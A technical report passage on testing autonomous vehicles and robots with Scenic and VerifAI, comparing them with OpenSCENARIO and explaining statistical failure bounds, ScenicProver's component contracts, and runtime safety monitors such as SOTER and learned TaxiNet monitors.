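| A company's use on its own account | None known |
| Use in a released product or a safety case | None known |

The last two rows are weak evidence that no such use exists, since companies rarely publish how they test. But the developers would have good reason to mention an industrial user if they had one. *Scenic for ROS* (Torfah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presented Scenic to robotics engineers, and the only example it followed from testing to retraining was still the TaxiNet study of 2020.

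### Funding and joint studies

Toyota supported some of the group's research through iCyPhy, a Berkeley centre for industrial cyber-physical systems. In the VerifAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge iCyPhy and Berkeley DeepDrive, an automated-driving research centre that companies pay to join. They also thank NVIDIA for donating the graphics card they used.

Toyota funded work on VerifAI but may still prefer its own tools. In 2023 the Toyota Research Institute of North America presented testing methods that address the same problems. Its researchers asked which language for writing requirements would let them score test results numerically, and how to search continuous parameters, such as speed, without first reducing them to a table of fixed values. They pointed to a 2019 method by Tuncali and Fainekos, which builds a tree of simulated drives and extends it towards situations not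 yet reached.

VerifAI's documentation lists two "industrial case studies", the one with Boeing and the one with AAA and LG. People from the companies co-wrote both papers. The list may omit other studies, since it still describes these two papers from 2020 as forthcoming. Boeing's later published work with Imperial College London used network verification instead.

In other examples, researchers used a company's material without the company taking part. The tutorial *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) works through a scenario from Voyage, a self-driving start-up that had published its safety tests. The car ahead repeatedly stops and starts, and the car under test has to brake in time. The researchers wrote the scenario in Scenic and ran it in CARLA and LGSVL. *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes how the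 group entered a competition with both tools and found failures in Apollo, software that Baidu had published.

### The end of LG's simulator

LG's team helped develop the interface between its LGSVL simulator and Scenic, according to Scenic's release notes. Scenic's credits also list an LG engineer among the code contributors.

LG suspended active development of the simulator, by then called SVL, on 1 January 2022. It did not plan to release any more versions, even to fix bugs, or to transfer the project to anyone else. The source code stayed online, but the last version needs an LG cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to launch simulations. LG said it would try to keep that service running until at least 30 June 2022, and did not plan to publish the service's code. Users had already made more than 500 copies of the simulator's code, which the licence lets them modify and share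 for non-commercial use. Anyone who wants to repeat the GoMentum simulations would probably have to start from one of these copies and replace the cloud service.

The partnership with CARLA has lasted longer. CARLA (2020) announced the integration of Scenic in December 2020 and described an "ongoing collaboration". The CARLA team contributed a much improved interface to Scenic 2.0, and CARLA's documentation still includes a Scenic tutorial. This is good evidence that a simulator's developers found Scenic useful, but carmakers may have different needs.

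### Releases and supported simulators

Both tools are still maintained. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists a Scenic release on 7 May 2026 and a VerifAI release the next day. It lists 3.1.1 as the current version of Scenic.

VerifAI has changed more slowly. Version 2.1.0, which added support for Scenic 3, came out in June 2023. In 2025 the latest version in its change log was still 2.1.1, which fixed a problem with Scenic programs containing more than ten objects.

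According to its release notes, Scenic 3.1 added an interface to the driving simulator MetaDrive and an experimental way to record simulated sensor data. It also fixed two bugs that could have affected tests. Objects at junctions or on the hard shoulder could get a heading of zero instead of the direction of traffic, and an object's default velocity was always zero, even when the program gave it a speed.

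| Simulator | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | driving | tested with versions 0.9.9 to 0.9.16 |
| MetaDrive | driving | new in Scenic 3.1 |
| Built-in simulator | driving, for debugging | now also moves pedestrians |
| Webots | robots | general interface; two older models need changes for current versions |
| X-Plane | aircraft taxiing | interface comes with VerifAI |
| Grand Theft Auto V | pictures of static scenes | needs a plug-in for the game |
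| LGSVL | driving | still in the documentation, but LG has abandoned the simulator |

Scenic's documentation has an entry for each of these except MetaDrive, which was added to the list later. The developers write that they "may get around to" updating the two older Webots models and would welcome a fix from someone else. A company that depends on one of these interfaces might have to maintain it itself.

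### Robots, a robot arm and football

In October 2024 Torfah and colleagues presented an interface between Scenic and ROS, the Robot Operating System, at a developers' conference in Odense. ROS is widely used open-source software that lets the parts of a robot exchange messages. When a simulation starts, the interface creates a ROS node for each agent in the Scenic program. A node is a small program that sends and receives messages. The agents' actions and their new positions and speeds pass through these nodes at every time step.

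Torfah and colleagues' main example was Toyota's Human Support Robot, which had to fetch a bottle of water in the Gazebo simulator. The Scenic program varied the layout of a corridor and the chairs in it. The search found runs in which the robot failed to avoid chairs while moving backwards, and others in which it had trouble planning a path. The researchers came from universities in Sweden and California, so this was another test of a company's product by outsiders.

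A second example, in Meta's home simulator Habitat, had two robots and a person in the same house. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot had to pick up a box from a bed while the person reached towards it. Spot then had to carry the box to the person in the living room without hitting the other robot, which was moving back and forth outside. In some runs Spot never set off for the living room because its navigation software could not plan a route. Those runs would satisfy a specification that only banned collisions.

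Torfah and colleagues also used Scenic to generate scenes for training a network to move a simulated robot arm to a target without touching an obstacle. A search for failures then showed that targets just beyond the obstacle were the hardest. Azad, Kim and colleagues at Berkeley wrote Scenic programs describing football situations with several players, in which networks could train or be tested. Engineers could also compare robot designs, as well as look for failures, by varying a robot's width and height together with the hills it had to cross.

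These demonstrations show that Scenic works outside driving, but they contain few measurements. The developers were still looking for users, since they ended by asking the audience which areas of robotics Scenic was useful for and which simulator to connect next.

### OpenSCENARIO and M-SDL

The car industry standardised OpenSCENARIO for describing traffic scenarios, and the standards body ASAM publishes it in two forms. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) points out that the two have little in common except the name.

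An OpenSCENARIO XML file is a list of instructions. An engineer might write that car B starts 20 metres ahead of car A at 15 m/s, and changes lanes when the gap falls below 10 metres. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the engineer describes what should happen, such as B starting in the next lane and ending up in front of A, and a tool has to find starting positions and movements that produce this.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) traces how the two forms developed. The XML version began with fixed values for every parameter, and version 1.1 added ranges. The standard omits conditions that link parameters, such as "B is slower than A", because engineers had not used them in practice. Meanwhile, researchers had been describing traffic in logic since at least 2011. Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, released its Measurable Scenario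 Description Language (M-SDL) around the time Scenic appeared. Industry interest in such languages led to OpenSCENARIO DSL in 2022.

"Measurable" in M-SDL's name refers to coverage, the share of possible situations that the tests have included. Suppose an engineer divides the gap in a cut-in into five ranges and the speed into four, which gives 20 combinations. If the tests have included 17 of them, coverage is 85%, and the report lists the missing three. In a 2019 interview with Automotive Industries, *from quantity of miles to quality of coverage*, Foretellix's Gil Amid suggested that regulators could use the company's tools to decide what counts as safe.

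| | Scenic | OpenSCENARIO XML | M-SDL and OpenSCENARIO DSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | every program defines a distribution | optional, for individual parameters | possible, but constraints are the main idea |
| Geometry | relative positions, 3D shapes, lines of sight | explicit positions and distances | relations between road users over time |
| Coverage | computed separately from saved results | computed separately | part of the language |
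| Tools | one free compiler from a university team | many simulators and test tools | Foretellix's commercial tools; newer research compilers |

Scenic defines an exact distribution over scenes, which helps engineers estimate how often a car fails. A tool that returns any scene satisfying a set of constraints doesn't provide that estimate. Coverage is better for finding what the tests have missed. If random sampling misses a rare combination, a coverage report lists it as untested, whereas a Scenic user would have to write code to check the saved results.

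Scenic also depends more on the simulator. Neurohr and colleagues contrast it with methods that give the whole scenario to an SMT solver, which looks for movements that satisfy every condition before any simulation starts. Scenic generates a scenario step by step and checks each state, so it may have to discard runs it has already simulated. A solver avoids these wasted runs, but its plan may fail in the simulator if the simulated cars brake or turn differently than they do in the solver's equations.

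There is public evidence of carmakers using OpenSCENARIO. According to Neurohr and colleagues, one manufacturer used the XML version to write scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system, based on a UN regulation. ASAM's *Application Story* describes a carmaker that used the DSL for a Level 4 system, which drives without human supervision under certain conditions. Its engineers could rerun the simulations automatically as the software changed and measure progress against the requirements. ASAM doesn't name the company and has an interest in promoting its standard, but no comparable account exists for Scenic.

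Free tools for the DSL are less mature. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (2026) describes a compiler that translates DSL scenarios into behaviour in CARLA. RoadLogic instead uses a logic solver to find a sequence of manoeuvres that fits the description, and a motion planner to turn that sequence into trajectories. Unlike an earlier tool for the DSL, it also checks whether the finished simulation matches the description. For several years, Scenic was therefore the easier choice for a university without a licence for commercial software.

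### Why companies may have stayed away

The cost of connecting Scenic to other software is well documented. Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, two researchers at Saitama University in Japan, connected it to Autoware, an open-source driving system that also runs on real vehicles, and to its simulator AWSIM. They call OpenSCENARIO "the industry standard" but chose Scenic for its probability distributions and constraints. The existing test software accepted only OpenSCENARIO XML, so they had to make three additions:

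- a converter for maps, because Scenic reads the OpenDRIVE format while Autoware and AWSIM use Lanelet2
- an interpreter that turns Scenic's actions into commands for the test software
- a shared clock, so that the simulator advances only when Scenic tells it to

They then tested a junction where buildings hid the crossing traffic. Dangerous encounters occurred in 10 of 25 runs when other cars could start anywhere on the approach road and set off after a random delay, and in 20 of 25 when the cars started near the junction and set off as the Autoware car approached. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that Scenic was worth the effort, because an engineer could make the same two changes in OpenSCENARIO XML with a parameter range and a trigger.

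As with CARLA, nearly all the time went to simulation rather than sampling. Ito and Azumi used the setup to test data from simulated roadside sensors as a safety measure. The data lowered the collision rate from 78% to 40%, though they assumed that it arrived instantly and without errors.

Scenic's driving library also has gaps. In a project plan from May 2026, a student about to work on Scenic with Fremont and Eric Vin listed limitations that "hinder real-world usage". The library failed on some OpenDRIVE maps and followed curved roads inaccurately. It also did not connect traffic lights to the lanes they control, so an engineer has to work out which light applies to a simulated car before programming it to stop at red. The student planned to fix these problems over the summer.

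University researchers have accepted such burdens. Recent work includes benchmarks, program generators and *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), which turns crash reports and traffic rules into Scenic programs and runs them in CARLA with Autoware driving. A research group can finish a paper with an interface that works for one version of one simulator, but a carmaker needs one that keeps working for years. LG's withdrawal shows the risk of depending on a partner's software.

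No company has publicly said that it rejected Scenic for these reasons, so the link to low uptake is an inference. The advantages of a standard may also have contributed, but that is an inference too. A carmaker that uses OpenSCENARIO can exchange scenarios with suppliers and test laboratories and switch to another vendor's tools, whereas a Scenic program runs only with Scenic.

Recorded driving may also be a factor. A company with a large fleet already has real examples of cut-ins and hesitating pedestrians. Replaying them saves the work of modeling traffic, writing programs and choosing distributions, although fixed recordings have limits.

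Scenic could be harder to use with simulators that are neural networks. It needs to place each object at exact coordinates and read back its position at every step. A network that generates video from earlier frames may not allow either. An engineer would then need a second network to estimate how close the car came to a pedestrian, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the robustness value.

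## Probability bounds, component contracts and runtime monitors

A safety case needs an estimate of how often a car will fail, but VerifAI's searches don't provide one. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ScenicProver* that falsification gives no probabilistic guarantee. Two of them, Fremont and Seshia, also helped develop VerifAI.

### Bounds from independent random runs

Random tests can put a bound on the probability of failure. Suppose a car passes each run with an unknown probability p and the runs are independent. The probability that it passes all n runs is then pⁿ. If p were 99%, the car would pass 1,000 runs in a row with a probability of only about four in 100,000, so 1,000 passes without a failure are strong evidence that p is higher.

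The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, turns this reasoning into a lower bound. The engineer first chooses a confidence level c. The bound is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of exactly 1 − c. For n runs without a failure, this means pⁿ = 1 − c, or

p = (1 − c)^(1/n)

With 1,000 clean runs and c = 99.9%, the bound is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 99.3%. The confidence level means that if engineers computed such bounds for many systems, at least 99.9% of the bounds would be correct.

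The method also works when some runs fail. In one of ScenicProver's experiments, 220 of 3,594 runs failed, so the observed pass rate was 93.9% and the bound was 92.55%.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of testing. The table assumes 99.9% confidence, no observed failures and 16.4 seconds per run, the average in ScenicProver's drone study.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time on one simulator |
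|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 688 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,905 | 1.3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69,075 | 13 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.9 million | 3.6 years |

A hundred simulators in parallel would finish the runs in the last row in about two weeks, but a plan that allows one failure needs 9.2 million runs.

The method requires a fixed number of runs, each drawn independently from the same distribution. Active samplers break this rule, and although they usually make the car look worse than it is, they can also make it look better. Suppose a car fails in 5% of scenes, all in heavy rain, but the nearest misses in its first few tests happen on dry roads with a short gap to the next car. A sampler that then runs 1,000 tests with short gaps in dry weather may find no failure. The formula would give 99.3%, although the true pass rate is 95%. Halton points aren't independent either, so the bound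 doesn't apply to them.

Choosing when to stop causes a similar problem. An engineer who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 1,000 clean runs in a row from almost any car. ScenicProver avoids this by using a fixed number of runs, which the user sets or the tool derives from a time budget.

### Contracts for components

If an engineer retrains a car's camera network, all earlier tests of the whole car are out of date, even though the brakes haven't changed. ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues revised in 2026, lets the engineer analyse the components separately and then combines the results. An ordinary Scenic behaviour can contain any Python code and read anything in the simulated world, so it is hard to tell what it depends on. A ScenicProver component must declare its inputs, outputs, sensor readings and actions, but its contents can still be a black box.

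Each contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, both in temporal logic, and a trace satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G holds for that trace. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a proof, or an assumption the engineer states openly. ScenicProver checks proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. For now, it can only translate components into Lean if they have no loops and do little more than arithmetic.

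The first case study is a car that must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead.

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | distance within 0.1 m, if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | assumed |
| Laser | distance within 0.1 m, if there is no rain or snow | assumed |
| Sensor filter | outputs the median of radar, laser and camera | Lean proof |
| Perception in all other conditions | distance within 0.1 m | simulation |
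| Speedometer | correct speed | assumed |
| Controller | full braking if the measured distance is too short | Lean proof |
| Brakes | full braking cuts the speed by 0.9 m/s per time step | assumed, with 99% probability at 99.9% confidence |

The researchers proved by hand in Lean that these contracts together imply the five-metre rule. This step combines multiplication with rounding, and no algorithm can settle every question of that kind. The result also assumes, among other things, that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second, or about 19 km/h. A run in which either car goes faster would satisfy the contract automatically, because the contract's assumption would be false.

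The two sensor guarantees are useful because the median lies between the radar and laser readings whatever the camera reports, so it is accurate whenever they are. For example, if the true distance is 12 metres and the radar reports 12.05, the laser 11.95 and the camera 20, the median is 12.05.

The published contract for the filter may contain a misprint. Its formula compares the first and second readings twice and never compares the first with the third, so readings of 12, 20 and 12 metres would give 20 instead of the median, 12. If this isn't a misprint, the Lean proof is still valid, because Lean checks only that the code matches the written contract. An engineer still has to check that the contract describes a median.

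### How ScenicProver combines evidence

Suppose tests show that perception works with a probability of at least p₁, at confidence c₁, and that the brakes work with a probability of at least p₂, at confidence c₂. Both then work with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂

In the worst case, the two components never fail in the same run, so their failure rates add up. With lower bounds of 92.55% for perception and 99% for the brakes, the failure rates are at most 7.45% and 1%, so both components work in at least 91.55% of runs. The bound falls with each added component, and would reach zero with twenty components at 95% each.

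The combined confidence is c₁c₂ only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, but independence makes little difference at high confidence levels. Two bounds that each hold with 99.9% confidence both hold with 99.8001% confidence if the evidence is independent, and with at least 99.8% if it isn't.

Vin and colleagues also introduce a new rule, the weak merge, for two contracts that cover the same component under different conditions. The merged contract guarantees less: if either assumption holds, at least one of the two guarantees holds. An engineer loses nothing by this when both contracts have the same guarantee, as with the 0.1-metre accuracy of the distance estimate. If the first assumption holds in a share q of all scenes, and p₂ is the bound for the remaining scenes, the merged bound is

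q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂

In the drone study, a proof covers 53% of scenes and tests give 99.60% for the rest, so the combined result is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.9960, or 99.81%.

An engineer rarely knows q exactly, so ScenicProver draws random scenes and checks whether each one meets the proof's conditions. If the weather is dry and the car ahead is wide enough, the proof applies and the scene counts as a pass. ScenicProver simulates only the other scenes, then applies the Clopper-Pearson method to the results from all the scenes.

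### Emergency braking and a drone

In the second study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must keep approaching each of them while it is far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a system that tracks visible features on the ground. The researchers assume both are accurate to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second.

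Each row of the table comes from eight hours of testing. The bounds hold at 99.8% confidence for the car and 99.9% for the drone.

| Analysis | Simulated runs | Passes by proof | Failures | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, baseline | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Car, with sensor guarantees | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% |
| Drone, baseline | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with sensor guarantees | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% |

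The drone results are easier to interpret, because the baseline tested whether the whole drone met its specification. Both analyses simulated nearly the same number of runs and found no failures, so the drop in the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%, comes entirely from the 1,980 scenes that the proof covered. Running ordinary tests on a second computer for the same eight hours would have lowered the bound about as much, without any assumptions about the sensors.

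Engineers would need far fewer simulated runs if the sensor guarantees covered more scenes. If they covered 99% of scenes, an engineer could show a failure rate below one in a million with about 69,000 runs instead of 6.9 million. But the guarantees would have to be at least as reliable as the failure rate being shown. If a sensor broke its guarantee in one scene in 10,000, the bound could be wrong.

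Vin and colleagues say their baseline for the car tests the system as a monolith, but according to their appendix, the tests checked only whether the distance estimate stayed accurate to within 0.1 metres. A run in which the estimate was briefly 0.2 metres off counted as a failure even if the car kept its distance. ScenicProver then combined the test result with the assumed 99% for the brakes. Testing the five-metre rule directly might have given a much higher bound than 91.55%, and perhaps higher than 94.59%. The analysis with sensor guarantees beat the baseline's eight-hour result in 15 minutes, but this is weak evidence that it would beat ordinary tests of the whole car.

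The proofs for the car took the researchers significant time. For the drone, which was about as complex, Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. An engineer doesn't have to trust Claude Code, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks every proof. Automating the proofs removes much of the labour that used to discourage people from using them, although people still have to write the contracts.

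Neither study used a trained network. The car's camera represents a learned component, but the researchers simulated it by adding a small random error to the true distance. In the drone study, the simulator drew new measurement errors at every time step. A real network's errors can last for a whole run, as TaxiNet's did when a shadow was in the picture. ScenicProver can test a real network as a black box, and Vin and colleagues plan a larger study of a real system.

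However many runs support them, the bounds also apply only to the simulator and to the distribution in the Scenic program.

### Switching to a safe controller

A contract's assumptions may stop holding while the system is in use. If the wind rises above 6 metres per second, the drone's proof no longer applies, and the drone needs a way to detect this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes deriving runtime monitors from contracts, but notes that a system can't directly monitor some of the properties engineers have verified. For example, a drone can measure the wind, but it can't compare its estimated distance from a wall with the true distance.

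Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a safe response. The car in the braking study has a simple version, a small filter that overrides the throttle controller and brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. The researchers proved that the filter works, so they didn't need to prove anything about the throttle controller.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework for robots around the same idea, known as the Simplex architecture. Each protected module has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, and a slower safe controller that engineers have verified. A decision module checks the robot's state at intervals of Δ and chooses between them:

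- While the advanced controller is in charge, the decision module computes every state the robot could reach within 2Δ, whatever the controller does. If any of these states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over.
- The advanced controller gets control back once the robot is in a smaller region from which no controller could make it unsafe within 2Δ.

The module looks 2Δ ahead because it won't check again until Δ has passed, and the safe controller may then need up to another Δ to act. In one of the paper's code examples, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so 2Δ is 300 milliseconds. A drone with a top speed of 5 metres per second can cover 1.5 metres in that time, so the safe controller must take over at least 1.5 metres from a wall, plus the distance the drone needs to stop. If Δ were one second, the 1.5 metres would become 10, and in a narrow street the safe controller would be in charge almost all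 the time.

Desai and colleagues proved that the robot never leaves the safe region if the safe controller can keep it there from any safe state and every part runs on time. The advanced controller only has to keep its commands within a known range. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which describes a version for the Robot Operating System, recommends such designs for learned components that are hard to verify in advance.

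The researchers tested SOTER on a simulated drone that patrolled a city. With the advanced controller alone, the drone took 10 seconds to complete a short test course but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between the two.

In 104 hours of simulated patrols, covering about 1,500 kilometres, there were 109 occasions when a safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched in time, but the computer had not run the safe controller soon enough. The proof assumes that every part runs on time, so these crashes don't contradict it. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee such timing, would prevent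 these crashes.

The proof also assumes that the robot's estimate of its own position is accurate. SOTER alone therefore could not have protected an aircraft from TaxiNet's errors. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, a decision module that uses this estimate will not detect the error.

Choosing a safe response is a separate problem from detecting a fault. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example of a monitor that detects weak brakes but can't determine on its own whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Stopping is reasonable for an aircraft taxiing on an empty runway but can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

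### Learning when to distrust TaxiNet

A monitor for TaxiNet has to work without the network's estimates. Nobody can write it as a formula either, because the conditions in which the network works are not known in advance. In their 2021 tutorial, Seshia and colleagues used VerifAI to learn monitors from simulations:

1. They simulated 500 runs from the Scenic program for taxiing.
2. They kept only information that an aircraft could observe reliably, such as the weather and the time of day, and left out the camera pictures.
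3. They labelled each moment by what happened shortly afterwards. A moment counted as safe if the aircraft met a 2.5-metre version of the centreline requirement in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps later. This delay gives the system time to react to an alert.
4. They trained a decision tree to predict the label, with weights that favoured false alarms over missed dangers.

The first monitor raised alerts mainly on clear afternoons. It had learned about the shadow problem from the data, without anyone examining plots or pictures. The aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centreline. The earlier Boeing study had dropped skid marks as a feature.

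The researchers then trained a second monitor that also used information about skid marks over the last ten steps. After ten steps on skid marks, this monitor switched to a simple controller, standing in for a human pilot, that steered the aircraft back to the centreline. It switched back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed the marks. A real aircraft would need to get the information about skid marks from somewhere other than TaxiNet's camera, perhaps a map of the runway.

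The tutorial illustrates both monitors with example runs but doesn't report how often they missed a failure or raised a false alarm. It says that learned monitors lack the hard guarantees that many monitors built from a specification provide.

### Choosing among several networks

In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a monitor performs when it can choose among 15 driving networks. If the monitor trusts none of them, it switches to a slow fail-safe controller based on CARLA's lane-following program. Seshia and Hazem Torfah, the tutorial's first author, co-wrote the paper.

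The monitor describes the current situation as a list of numbers ξ, covering the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at a junction and how far away other road users are. For each network c, it estimates the probability of a violation as

σ(θ_c · ξ)

where θ_c is a list of learned weights and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The monitor picks the network with the lowest estimate, or the fail-safe controller if even that estimate is above a chosen limit. To learn the weights, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations in situations drawn from a Scenic program, each time testing the network and situation with the most uncertain estimate.

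They used two tasks to compare the monitor with averaging the networks' outputs. In the first, the car had to stay in its lane. In the second, it also had to avoid pedestrians and other cars. When each network had trained in a different kind of situation and the tests used only those situations, averaging succeeded in fewer than half of the runs on the first task and slightly more than 10% on the second. The monitor succeeded in up to 80% and 70% of runs, but only with a false-alarm rate of 30%, where a false alarm is an unnecessary switch to the fail-safe controller.

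The monitor helped less in the other tests. In tests with situations that none of the networks had trained on, every method failed in more than half of the runs unless the fail-safe controller was available. When all the networks had trained on the full range of situations, averaging did slightly better on the first task than the monitor without the fail-safe controller. Choosing a network is most useful when the networks have different weaknesses and at least one of them can handle the current situation.

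Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that, with more training runs, the monitor's choices approach those of the best possible monitor of the same form. The proof doesn't limit the failure rate, because if all 15 networks fail in fog, even the best choice among them fails. It also assumes that the formula above describes the true probabilities.

Even in the best result on the lane-keeping task, which used specialised networks, the car violated its specification in a fifth of the runs, so an engineer should test the monitor too. Seshia and colleagues suggest using VerifAI to search for failures of the whole system with its monitor switched on. After fixing the failures, the engineer can run a preset number of new, independent random tests. The Clopper-Pearson bound from those tests applies to the network, the monitor and the fail-safe controller together.
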